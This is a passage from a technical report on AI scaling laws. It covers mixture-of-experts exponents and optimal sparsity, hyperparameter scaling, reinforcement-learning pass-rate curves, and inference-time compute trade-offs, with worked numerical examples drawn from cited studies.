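The same formula gives both results. If we hold the data at 130 billion tokens, the advantage of sparse models shrinks as the models get larger, as in the experiments of Clark and colleagues. The loss with 32 experts is lower than the dense loss by 0.22 at 100 million active parameters, by 0.14 at 1 billion and by 0.09 at 10 billion. But if each model gets the best division of compute between size and data, the advantage grows with compute, as Krajewski and colleagues found. A dense model then needs about 2.9 times as much compute to match a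 sparse one trained with 10^20 FLOP, and about 3.5 times as much at 10^22. Developers who increase their budgets usually increase both size and data, so the growing advantage is the relevant one for most forecasts.

### What sparsity does to the exponents

The fitted coefficients of Ludziejewski and colleagues also show which exponents change. The last column in the table follows from the other two.

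| Experts | Size exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.219 | 0.097 |
| 32 | 0.156 | 0.265 | 0.098 |

A sparse model with 32 experts has a size exponent 14% lower than a dense model's and a data exponent 35% higher. Adding data helps the sparse model more than the dense one, and adding active parameters helps it less, perhaps because it already has many other parameters. The two changes nearly cancel in the compute exponent. The fits of Krajewski and colleagues imply even closer compute exponents, 0.063 for dense models and 0.065 for sparse ones.

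This explains why the gain grows so slowly. Even doubling it from 20 to 40 takes a hundred thousand times more compute, whereas the transformer's gain over the LSTM roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster with a good curve for dense models would therefore have had nearly the right slope for sparse models, and would mainly have needed a new starting point.

Liu and Gore hypothesized in 2026 that adding experts should change constants and little else. The experiments support this for compute, at least approximately, but not for model size and data taken separately, if the joint fit is right. A researcher who only enlarged the model would conclude that sparsity had changed the exponent, and one who only added data would conclude that it had changed in the opposite direction.

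The best division of compute between model size and training data also changed. Under the joint law, the optimal dense model at 10^22 FLOP has 18.8 billion parameters and is trained on 89 billion tokens, while the optimal model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and is trained on 137 billion tokens. The number of tokens per active parameter therefore rises from about 5 to 11. At 10^20 FLOP, it rises from 6 to 37. Developers who kept the dense ratio would have made their sparse models too large and trained them on too few tokens.

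The size of the gain is much less certain than the finding that it grows slowly. At 10^20 FLOP, one fit gives a gain of 20 and the other a gain of about 3. The larger figure is for a 64-fold expansion with fine-grained experts and the smaller is for 32 full-size experts, so they should differ somewhat. The fitted irreducible losses also differ, at 0.47 and 1.36, as do the exponents. With a compute exponent of 0.063, reducing the reducible loss by 10% takes about 5 times the compute, compared with 3 times for an exponent of 0.094. A forecaster who took the gain from one study and the slope from the other could easily be off by several times.

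### How sparse a model should be

These studies left open how few of its parameters a model should use. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, made sparsity S, the share of experts that a token does not use, a variable in its own right:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1-S)^λ + d/((1-S)^δ N^γ)

N is the total number of parameters. The fitted δ and γ were both about 0.160, so the last term depends on (1-S)N, which is roughly the number of active parameters. The law therefore has one term for total parameters and another for active parameters.

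At budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, the sparsest models had the lowest loss when total size could grow freely. The benefit did not shrink as the budget rose, which is further evidence against the earlier prediction that it would. When total size was fixed, loss was lowest at a particular level of sparsity. Below about 500 million total parameters, that level was usually zero, because a small sparse model does too little computation per token. To test their law, Abnar and colleagues fitted it without the models at 98% sparsity and then predicted those models' losses. The law explained 99% of the variance in the data used for fitting but only 68% in the models left out, so it was less accurate at the high levels of sparsity that developers were moving toward.

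In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Zhao, Fu and colleagues reached a different recommendation. From 446 experiments at Tencent, they built a law with five variables: training data, total size, active size, the number of active experts and the share of these that every token uses. They found that loss is lowest when a model with 20 billion parameters uses 43% of them, and when a model with a trillion uses 20%. But they held total size and data fixed, so models with more active parameters also got more compute. When they took compute into account, the best share of active parameters fell to between 5% and 9%. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 are sparser, at about 3%.

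If more sparsity always helps at equal compute, something other than compute must limit how sparse a model should be. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, look for that limit in the hardware. A very sparse model spreads its experts over many chips, which spend more time waiting because tokens have to travel between them. A cluster could at most deliver its peak speed times the training period. The useful compute is lower because the model can use only a share of that speed and interruptions take up some of the time. Useful compute depends on the model's design, so two models with the same nominal training compute can take very different amounts of machine time.

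Sarkar and colleagues fitted a loss formula to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. They took the formula of Abnar and colleagues and added a factor of G^0.95 to the denominator of the last term, which reduces the loss penalty for sparsity when experts are small. With a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, the predicted loss kept falling up to the sparsest design they considered, which left 98.5% of parameters idle. They then considered training for five days on four servers with Nvidia B200 chips, which could not deliver that budget at sparsities above 96%. When they counted only the compute the servers could deliver, the best design was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design. In test runs of models with up to 250 billion total parameters, the ranking of designs by loss also changed when they measured compute in hardware time instead of FLOP.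 Gains measured in FLOP, as in nearly all these studies, can therefore overstate what a developer saves in time and money.

The same work raises doubt about whether dense and sparse models have the same irreducible loss. Krajewski and colleagues and Ludziejewski and colleagues assumed that they do, because the unpredictability of text should not depend on the network. The formula with a separate sparsity term allows the irreducible loss to vary, and the two groups that used it got opposite results. Abnar and colleagues' fit has it falling from 1.40 in a dense model to 1.22 at 95% sparsity, while Sarkar and colleagues' fit has it rising from 0.50 to 0.58. Sarkar and colleagues define sparsity by parameters instead of experts, but that difference is too small to explain the opposite results. They warn that their data determine only two of the eleven coefficients, the exponents for data and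 granularity, while the others can change together with little effect on the fit. A formula can predict losses accurately within its range even if its separate terms mean little, so whether sparsity changes the irreducible loss remains unknown.

### Learning rate and batch size

Scaling laws describe well-tuned models, and the best tuning settings also change predictably with scale. Developers cannot try many settings on a frontier model, so they find the best learning rate and batch size for small models and extrapolate. If sparse models need different settings, a developer who applies rules derived from dense models will get a higher loss and may wrongly blame the sparse architecture.

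The most thorough test is in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) by Tian, Chen and colleagues on the Ling Team at the Chinese company Ant Group. They did 1,800 training runs on models with 10 to 324 million active parameters and activation ratios of 1, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32. For each model they tried combinations of up to eight learning rates and seven batch sizes, and they counted every setting within 0.1% of the lowest loss as near-optimal.

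At a fixed activation ratio, the best learning rate followed a power law in training compute C, and the best batch size, in tokens per update, followed one in the number of training tokens D. The exponents varied somewhat between the four ratios but showed no clear trend. Tian and colleagues therefore used one exponent for all of them and let the activation ratio A change only the prefactor:

h* = k X^g A^d

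Here h* is the best setting and X is the quantity it depends on. The fitted laws are:

Learning rate = 0.8343 × C^-0.1385 × A^0.1361

Batch size = 6.4765 × D^0.5181 × A^-0.0841

For a training run with 3 × 10^20 FLOP and 159 billion tokens, the formulas give a dense model (A = 1) a learning rate of 0.00122 and a batch of 4.1 million tokens. Using only 1/64 of the model's experts multiplies the learning rate by 64^-0.1361, or 0.57, which lowers it to 0.00069. It also multiplies the batch size by 64^0.0841, or 1.42, which raises it to 5.8 million tokens. A 60-fold increase in compute would change the learning rate by about as much.

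Tian and colleagues tested this case. The model had 12 billion parameters in total, twice as many as any in the fit, and its activation ratio, compute and training data all lay outside the fitted range. They fixed their predictions before looking at the results, and the predicted settings fell within the region of lowest loss. Two earlier rules, DeepSeek's and Step Law, gave losses 0.7% and 0.9% higher with their published coefficients. But when Tian and colleagues refitted those rules to their own runs, still without the activation ratio, the difference shrank to about 0.1%. If loss falls as C^-0.05, a 0.9% difference corresponds to almost 20% of the compute, and 0.1% to only about 2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from refitting the rules to the current training recipe, and relatively little from adding sparsity to the formula.

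The evidence for a shared exponent is moderate. In cross-validation, Tian and colleagues left out one activation ratio or one model size at a time and predicted its best settings from the rest. A formula whose exponent varied with the activation ratio predicted about as well as one with a shared exponent. They chose the shared exponent because it requires fewer coefficients, but acknowledge that the exponent may still change with sparsity. Other groups' exponents are encouragingly similar. DeepSeek's 2024 rule has a learning-rate exponent of -0.125, close to the -0.1385 that Tian and colleagues found with a different training algorithm. Step Law has a batch-size exponent of 0.571, compared with 0.518 in Tian and colleagues' formula.

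As Tian and colleagues recount, Wang and colleagues in 2024 and the Step Law team in 2025 reported that the rules for dense models transferred well to sparse ones. Other groups found that sparse models trained best with lower learning rates and larger batches. The fitted laws suggest that these findings disagreed because the changes are small in mildly sparse models. At an activation ratio of 1/4, the best learning rate is only 17% lower than in a dense model and the best batch size is 12% larger. Neighbouring learning rates on the grid of Tian and colleagues differ by about 40%, and neighbouring batch sizes by a factor of two, so a search of ordinary precision on such a model would easily miss both changes.

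Ludziejewski and colleagues had already included the number of experts, E, in their rule for the learning rate, under which the rate falls as E^-0.25. At 32 experts, their rule lowers the rate by 58%, while the newer law lowers it by 38%. Their rule leaves out the length of training, which may account for part of the gap. They fitted it on dense models and models with 8 experts, and it still worked at 32. A version that left out the number of experts gave clearly worse learning rates there.

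### Gradient noise in the experts

Tian and colleagues explain both changes by the noise in each training step. Each step uses a sample of tokens to estimate the best direction for each parameter, and a smaller sample gives a noisier estimate. The attention layers learn from all B tokens in the batch, but an expert learns only from the tokens it receives, about AB if the router spreads them evenly. In the example above, a feed-forward layer in the dense model learns from 4.1 million tokens per step, while an expert in the sparse one learns from about 91,000.

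A larger batch reduces this noise, but it also means fewer steps for the same training data. The extra loss from a poorly chosen batch size is then roughly

u (B/D)^p + v B^-q + w (AB)^-q

The first term is the cost of taking fewer steps, the second the noise in the shared layers and the third the noise in the experts. The batch size that minimises the sum is

B* = [q (v + w A^-q)/(p u)]^(1/(p+q)) × D^(p/(p+q))

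The activation ratio A appears only in the prefactor, the part in square brackets, so the exponent of D is p/(p+q) at every level of sparsity, as in the fitted law. As A falls, the best batch size grows more slowly than 1/A, because larger batches mean fewer steps and the shared layers do not need them. Each expert therefore still receives fewer tokens per step, and a lower learning rate limits the damage from its noisier updates. The argument predicts the direction of both changes but not their size, and it does not explain why the best learning rate depends on compute.

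One control experiment fits the learning-rate law poorly. In the main runs, Tian and colleagues kept two experts active and varied the activation ratio by adding inactive experts, so the sparser models were also larger. To separate the two effects, they kept 64 experts and activated four instead of two, which doubles the ratio without changing the total size. The formula predicts that the learning rate stays about the same or rises slightly, since the higher ratio raises it and the extra compute per token lowers it. Instead, the best learning rate on the grid fell. They count this as agreement with their law, but it remains unclear whether the learning rate depends on the activation ratio or on the model's total size. In the held-out test, the refitted Step Law, which uses total size but not activation ratio, came within about 0.1% of their loss.

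## Training experiments on reinforcement learning for reasoning

Recurrent networks, transformers and sparse models all learn by predicting text, so researchers could compare them by a single measure, the loss. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards correct answers instead, and researchers usually measure its progress by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This change required new formulas, and those published since 2025 predict the later part of a training run fairly well from the earlier part. But the formulas differ on the shape of the curve, and the level at which it flattens depends on details of the training recipe.

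### How a model learns from checkable problems

Training starts from a pretrained model, which developers often first train on worked solutions so that it writes out its reasoning. It requires many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. At each training step, the model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, and the answers differ because it picks tokens at random according to its probabilities. The program marks each answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of right answers more probable and those of wrong answers less probable. The updated model then writes the answers for the next step.

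GRPO, a widely used algorithm, sets the size of each adjustment by comparing an answer with the others to the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so a correct answer is 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards and uses the results, 1.73 and -0.58, as weights for the adjustments. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so how useful a problem set is depends on what the model can already do.

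### Why the pretraining formulas do not carry over

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, which changes as the model improves, and developers often reuse a limited set of problems many times. There is therefore no obvious counterpart to D, the number of training tokens in the two-term formula. The model's loss on ordinary text can still be measured, but reducing it is no longer the goal of training.

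A pass rate R cannot exceed 1, so researchers can model its distance from a ceiling A as a power law in compute C, much like reducible loss: R = A - K/C^B. But this formula gives negative pass rates at low compute, so it can describe only the later part of a run.

Researchers had a similar problem earlier with programs that learn to play games, which may learn for a long time before their scores rise. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least training compute any of their models needed to reach that score. Measured this way, performance followed power laws in model size and in the amount of interaction with the game.

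The new measure restored the functional form, but it cannot predict how good a program will be, because it expresses performance as compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They instead rated their programs as chess players are rated, by how often one outscored another on the same game levels. In two games, the rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the fitted line still held when they increased compute a hundredfold. In one of the games, however, the best model size fell over part of the compute range before rising again, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

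### A sigmoid with a ceiling

The most extensive experiments on language models are by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of these, and every 100 steps they had the model answer each one 16 times. They fitted the average pass rate R with

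R(C) = R0 + (A - R0)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours, and R0 is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around M. The curve is a sigmoid when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

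*EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how scores rise as agents learn in realistic environments, suggests why the curve has this shape. If y is the share of the total gain already made, the formula implies that y grows at a rate of By(1 - y) per unit of log compute. *EdgeBench* interprets y as abilities that help the model acquire more and 1 - y as what is left to learn. Growth is therefore slow at first, when the model has few of these abilities, and slow again at the end, when little is left to learn. But several other S-shaped curves fitted the data almost equally well, so the fit alone does not support this account of learning.

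Well past the midpoint, the sigmoid approaches R = A - K/C^B, with K = (A - R0)M^B. Pretraining loss follows the same kind of power law, with the irreducible loss in place of the ceiling A, but its exponent is much smaller. In Khatri and colleagues' largest run B was 1.70, so doubling the compute left 31% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.18, doubling the compute leaves 88% of the reducible loss. The two exponents describe different quantities, but they show how much sooner reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems levels off.

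Khatri and colleagues also fitted the plain power law with a ceiling. It gave a ceiling of 1.0 on data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours of that run, although the pass rate was levelling off near 0.65. When they excluded data from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the estimate dropped to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the late part of the run, which a forecaster would not yet have.

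### Which choices move the ceiling

LSTMs and transformers appeared to share the same irreducible loss. The ceiling in reinforcement learning is different, because developers can move it.

Khatri and colleagues first changed one design choice at a time in a basic recipe, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. The GPUs that generate answers and the GPUs that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the formula that turns rewards into updates also raised the ceiling considerably. Different ways of normalising the rewards gave similar results.

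They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings were all within about 0.02 of each other, which was also the margin of error they estimated from three runs of the same recipe. The runs differed mainly in efficiency. Returning to the older update formula, for instance, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Even the precision fix no longer made much difference, though it helped again in a larger sparse model. So the same change can move the ceiling or affect only efficiency, depending on the rest of the recipe.

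Larger changes to the set-up did move the ceiling of the finished recipe:

| Set-up | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint M (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger sparse model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

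Longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling of the fitted curve but more than quadruple the compute needed to reach its midpoint. If we assume a starting pass rate of 0.35, the curve for larger batches overtakes the standard one only at about 34,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who compared the two at 16,000 would have chosen the standard setup, which has the lower ceiling.

When two recipes have different ceilings, the compute-equivalent gain of the one with the higher ceiling has no finite value at levels the other cannot reach. For example, if the other's ceiling is a pass rate of 0.52, no amount of compute will bring it to 0.60.

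### Predicting the pass rate of a longer run

Khatri and colleagues' main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the larger batches. They fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000, which gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and M = 10,909, then predicted the rest. We can reproduce the prediction for the end of the run, again assuming a starting pass rate of 0.35:

(M/C)^B = (10,909/100,000)^1.70 = 0.023

Share of the total gain = 1/(1 + 0.023) = 0.977

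R = 0.35 + (0.645 - 0.35) × 0.977 = 0.638

Raising the assumed starting value from 0.25 to 0.45 changes the result only from 0.636 to 0.641. The measured pass rates closely followed the predicted curve, and refitting the curve to the whole run raised the ceiling only from 0.645 to 0.655.

This test was fairly easy because the fitted curve had already made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours, reaching a pass rate of 0.624. A forecast of no further improvement would have been off by about 1.4 percentage points. Other extrapolations also began late. For the sparse model, Khatri and colleagues fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000, over which the fitted curve rises from 90% to 98% of its total gain. For standard ScaleRL, they fitted the first 8,000 and predicted up to 16,000, over which the curve rises from 90% to 97%. These tests are good evidence that a stable run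 keeps flattening as expected, but they provide little evidence about whether a fit made before the midpoint could estimate the ceiling, which a developer would most like to know before paying for a long run.

### Other formulas for the same kind of training

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model much more. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured the failure rate, L = 1 - R, on 500 held-out problems. For each model it fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent k that depends on the number of parameters N:

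log L = E(N) - k(N) log C, with k(N) = k_max/(1 + N0/N)

They fitted k_max = 0.152 and N0 = 17.4 billion to base models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the fit predicted the exponent of the 72-billion model well. By this formula, ten times the compute reduces failures by 25% in the 72-billion model, by 10% in a 7-billion model and by only 1% in the smallest. The exponent cannot exceed k_max, so further increases in model size improve learning speed less and less. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with different constants. The fits imply an exponent of about 0.07 for a 70-billion Llama model, compared with 0.10 for the corresponding 72-billion Qwen model.

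This law has no floor, so it implies that every model would eventually solve every problem. Tan and colleagues also present an S-shaped alternative with a floor that depends on model size. Fitted to the first 30% of each run, it predicted the rest well. Their power law and the sigmoid of Khatri and colleagues therefore conflict less than their formulas suggest. A short stretch of a sigmoid looks like a power law, but the apparent exponent changes along the curve. In the example above, the local exponent for the fall in failure rate is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.03 at 100,000 GPU-hours. Tan and colleagues' exponents for their largest models lie between these two values.

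In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They fitted the pass rate as a straight line in log compute, without a ceiling, because most of their runs were too short to determine one. The line eventually predicts pass rates above 100%, and they present it only as a local approximation to the sigmoid. Their law also accounts for pretraining, which the other studies treat as given. The height of the line depends on the pretraining loss, and its slope depends mainly on the number of pretraining tokens. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

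He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, returned to a formula close to the one used for pretraining. They trained models that use tools and measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, a quantity with no upper limit. As they increased each of three kinds of data, this quantity fell toward a floor, following a power law. For an 8-billion-parameter model that did mathematics and coding, the exponent was 0.41 for the number of different environments, 0.26 for the number of tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts at the same tasks. The three exponents ranked in the same order in all 21 settings they tried, but the values varied, and they claim only the order as a general result.

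| Study | Quantity fitted | Form | With unlimited resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate | Sigmoid in log compute | Levels off at a ceiling |
| Tan and colleagues | Failure rate | Power law in compute or data | Every problem solved |
| Shen and colleagues | Pass rate | Straight line in log compute | Exceeds 100% |
| He, Chen and colleagues | Negative log of success rate | Power law with a floor, in data | Levels off at a floor |

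Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line to the first 200 steps of each training run of a 14-billion-parameter model, and the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute, the straight line better predicted the run on mathematics alone, while the sigmoid better predicted a run on mathematics and code, which had begun to level off. They also showed mathematically that both forms can approximate the same learning process over a limited range. Researchers therefore agree fairly well about the middle of the curve but disagree about where it ends, because few runs are long enough to show that.

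### Dividing the compute within a run

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours and three base models to look for a rule for dividing the compute of a reinforcement learning run. The number of answers generated in a run is the product of the problems per batch, the answers per problem and the number of training steps. As the compute budget grew, the best number of answers per problem rose, then levelled off. On easier problems it reached 512, and even 2,048 gave no further improvement. On hard problems it levelled off earlier, because many additional answers went to problems the model never solved. When the problem set shrank from 6,000 problems to 500, it levelled off at 256 instead of 512.

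Tan and colleagues also found that larger budgets favour more answers per problem. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no effect, but they tried only 8 to 32 answers and kept the total batch size fixed. The tendency for larger budgets to favour more answers therefore seems to hold across models and problem sets, but the best number of answers has to be measured again for each, and there is so far no equivalent of Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter.

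### How little the experiments cover

Khatri and colleagues start their fits for their largest run at 1,500 GPU-hours, so even this run covers less than a hundredfold range of compute. The run is also small by the standards of leading developers. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek had already used about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3.

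Most of the experiments on language models concern mathematics, and their results do not transfer reliably to other subjects. After training on mathematics, Tan and colleagues' models improved on other mathematics tests but barely on code and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found extrapolation less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. When Khatri and colleagues trained a single model on mathematics and code together, the curves for the two subjects differed, with B at 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

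Developers can also add harder problems, start from a better pretrained model or change the training recipe, and any of these may start a new curve with a higher ceiling. A law fitted to one run does not predict how often this will happen. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) accordingly presents the formulas of Khatri and colleagues and Tan and colleagues as "a reading device rather than a universal law".

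### How much reinforcement learning buys per unit of compute

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning makes poor use of additional compute. He used OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models, which show performance against the logarithm of compute, separately for reinforcement learning and for inference. The slope for reinforcement learning was about half as steep as the slope for inference, so a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

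To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord used estimates by Jones and by Epoch AI that 1,000 times more inference-time compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so the essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* concludes that such a step would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord relates this to how little information the training provides. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right.

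Ord attributes the large early gains to how little compute developers started with. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Developers could increase that about 27-fold before it matched the compute used for pretraining, but a 10,000-fold increase would use 375 times as much as pretraining. Ord therefore expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to come from longer reasoning, which developers have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

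Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already sometimes solve, but objects that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the method has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. It also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of inference-time compute would have made possible, so there is no meaningful exchange rate between the two on those tasks.

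The experiments support the first part of this reply. The precision fix alone raised a ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so a slope estimated from one developer's charts partly reflects the recipe of the time. The slope also depends on how far along its curve a run is. With B = 1.70, a tenfold increase in compute centred on the midpoint yields 75% of the total gain, and the next tenfold increase yields only 12%. Longer answers may also explain some of the shallow slope. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of that number, and 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

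With a fixed recipe and fixed problems, however, a sigmoid implies that additional reinforcement learning compute eventually stops helping, whereas on Ord's straight line it always helps, if slowly. His figure of a million is therefore best read as a rough estimate for the recipes of 2024 and 2025. His more general point, that developers cannot keep multiplying reinforcement learning compute as cheaply as they did at first, depends much less on the exact slope.

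How much compute to use for reinforcement learning also depends on what the same compute would achieve in pretraining. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total compute budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. At least for small models that solve chess puzzles, the benefit of additional reinforcement learning did not fall behind that of additional pretraining as budgets grew.

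## Experiments on compute spent while a model answers

After reinforcement learning ends and a model's parameters are fixed, its score usually still rises if it reasons for longer or attempts a problem many times. A scaling law based only on training compute can't predict this rise because it gives one score per model. Researchers have measured how performance rises with inference-time compute, and some have fitted laws that include both training and inference-time compute. The curves are again smooth, but their exponents depend on the test problems as well as the model.

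### Three ways to spend compute on an answer

In longer reasoning, the model writes more tokens before it answers. Each step can build on earlier ones, so the model can correct its mistakes. In repeated sampling, it makes many independent attempts at the same problem, and a vote or a scoring program picks one of the answers. In search guided by a checker, a program or second model scores partial solutions, and the system extends only the promising ones. Developers can combine these methods, as OpenAI did when o1 reached 93% on the AIME.

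Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so k attempts of T tokens each by a model with N parameters take about 2NkT FLOP. Two methods that use the same number of FLOP can still differ in speed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Longer reasoning gave more accuracy per token than majority voting, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel. *Kinetics* (2025) adds that studies based on FLOP largely ignore memory access, a major bottleneck when models run. Most of the comparisons below use FLOP, and their results might differ if measured in time or money.

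### A measured exchange rate in Hex

The first clear measurement came from the board game Hex, more than three years before o1. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself, to train about 200 networks. The network suggests moves, and a tree search explores what might follow from them. Training the networks took only about 500 GPU-hours.

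Jones rated the networks on the Elo scale used in chess. Between random and perfect play, multiplying training compute by ten added about 500 points on every board size from 3×3 to 9×9. At that rate, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of their games.

During training, every search had 64 nodes (positions in the tree). Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes on the 9×9 board without retraining the networks. Each network's rating followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of inference-time compute. Ten times more training compute reduced the inference-time compute needed for a given rating by a factor of about 15, until the search reached a single node. A hundred times more training compute would therefore reduce it by a factor of about 225, compared with 1,000 in the rule of thumb Ord used for language models.

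Jones had expected that replacing training compute would take much less inference-time compute than this. He thinks inference-time compute is a good substitute at all because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

Later work supports parts of this result. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible formula to the inference-time curve of one of Jones's networks and extrapolated it accurately. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. But the 2024 paper cites only Jones for the trade-off, so the factor of 15 comes from one game and one board size.

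### Repeated sampling and coverage

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied repeated sampling in language models. They measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. On mathematics and programming tasks, they usually drew 10,000 attempts per problem.

Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose over the whole range of attempts, often from almost zero. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one. But Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the competitive programming problems even with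 10,000 attempts, possibly because its training data contained too little code.

For most models and tasks, coverage c followed

-log c = a k^-b

The negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. The law of He, Chen and colleagues for reinforcement learning also uses the negative logarithm of a success rate. Brown and colleagues describe this power law for attempts as fitting less exactly than training laws do, and one Llama model's results on formal proofs clearly departed from it.

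Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give fitted constants for the Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics problems. They imply the following coverage:

| Model | Exponent b | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.194 | 0.03% | 3.7% | 26% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.280 | 0.14% | 16% | 61% |
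| Pythia 12B | 0.370 | 1.6% | 47% | 87% |

For the 160-million-parameter model, Brown and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, so the formula is roughly right at both ends of that range.

They also noticed that, on a logarithmic axis, the curves of models in one family looked like the same S-curve shifted sideways. If they were exactly that, a stronger model would match a weaker one with fewer attempts by a constant factor, and the exponent b would be the same throughout the family. But the fitted exponent almost doubles from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. The curves may not be exact power laws, in which case fitting different stretches of the same curve would give different exponents.

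A small model with many attempts can need less compute than a large model with fewer, depending on the target coverage and the task. An attempt by the 12-billion-parameter model takes about 75 times as much compute as one by the 160-million-parameter model. According to the fitted curves, the small model needs less compute up to a coverage of about 80%, and the large one needs less beyond that. Brown and colleagues also compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal FLOP. The smaller model always had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger one was almost always better at competitive programming.

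### Why the average follows a power law

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1-p)^k, so the failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially with k, not as a power law. At p = 0.01, the chance of still having no solution is 90% after 10 attempts, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that individual problems behave this way.

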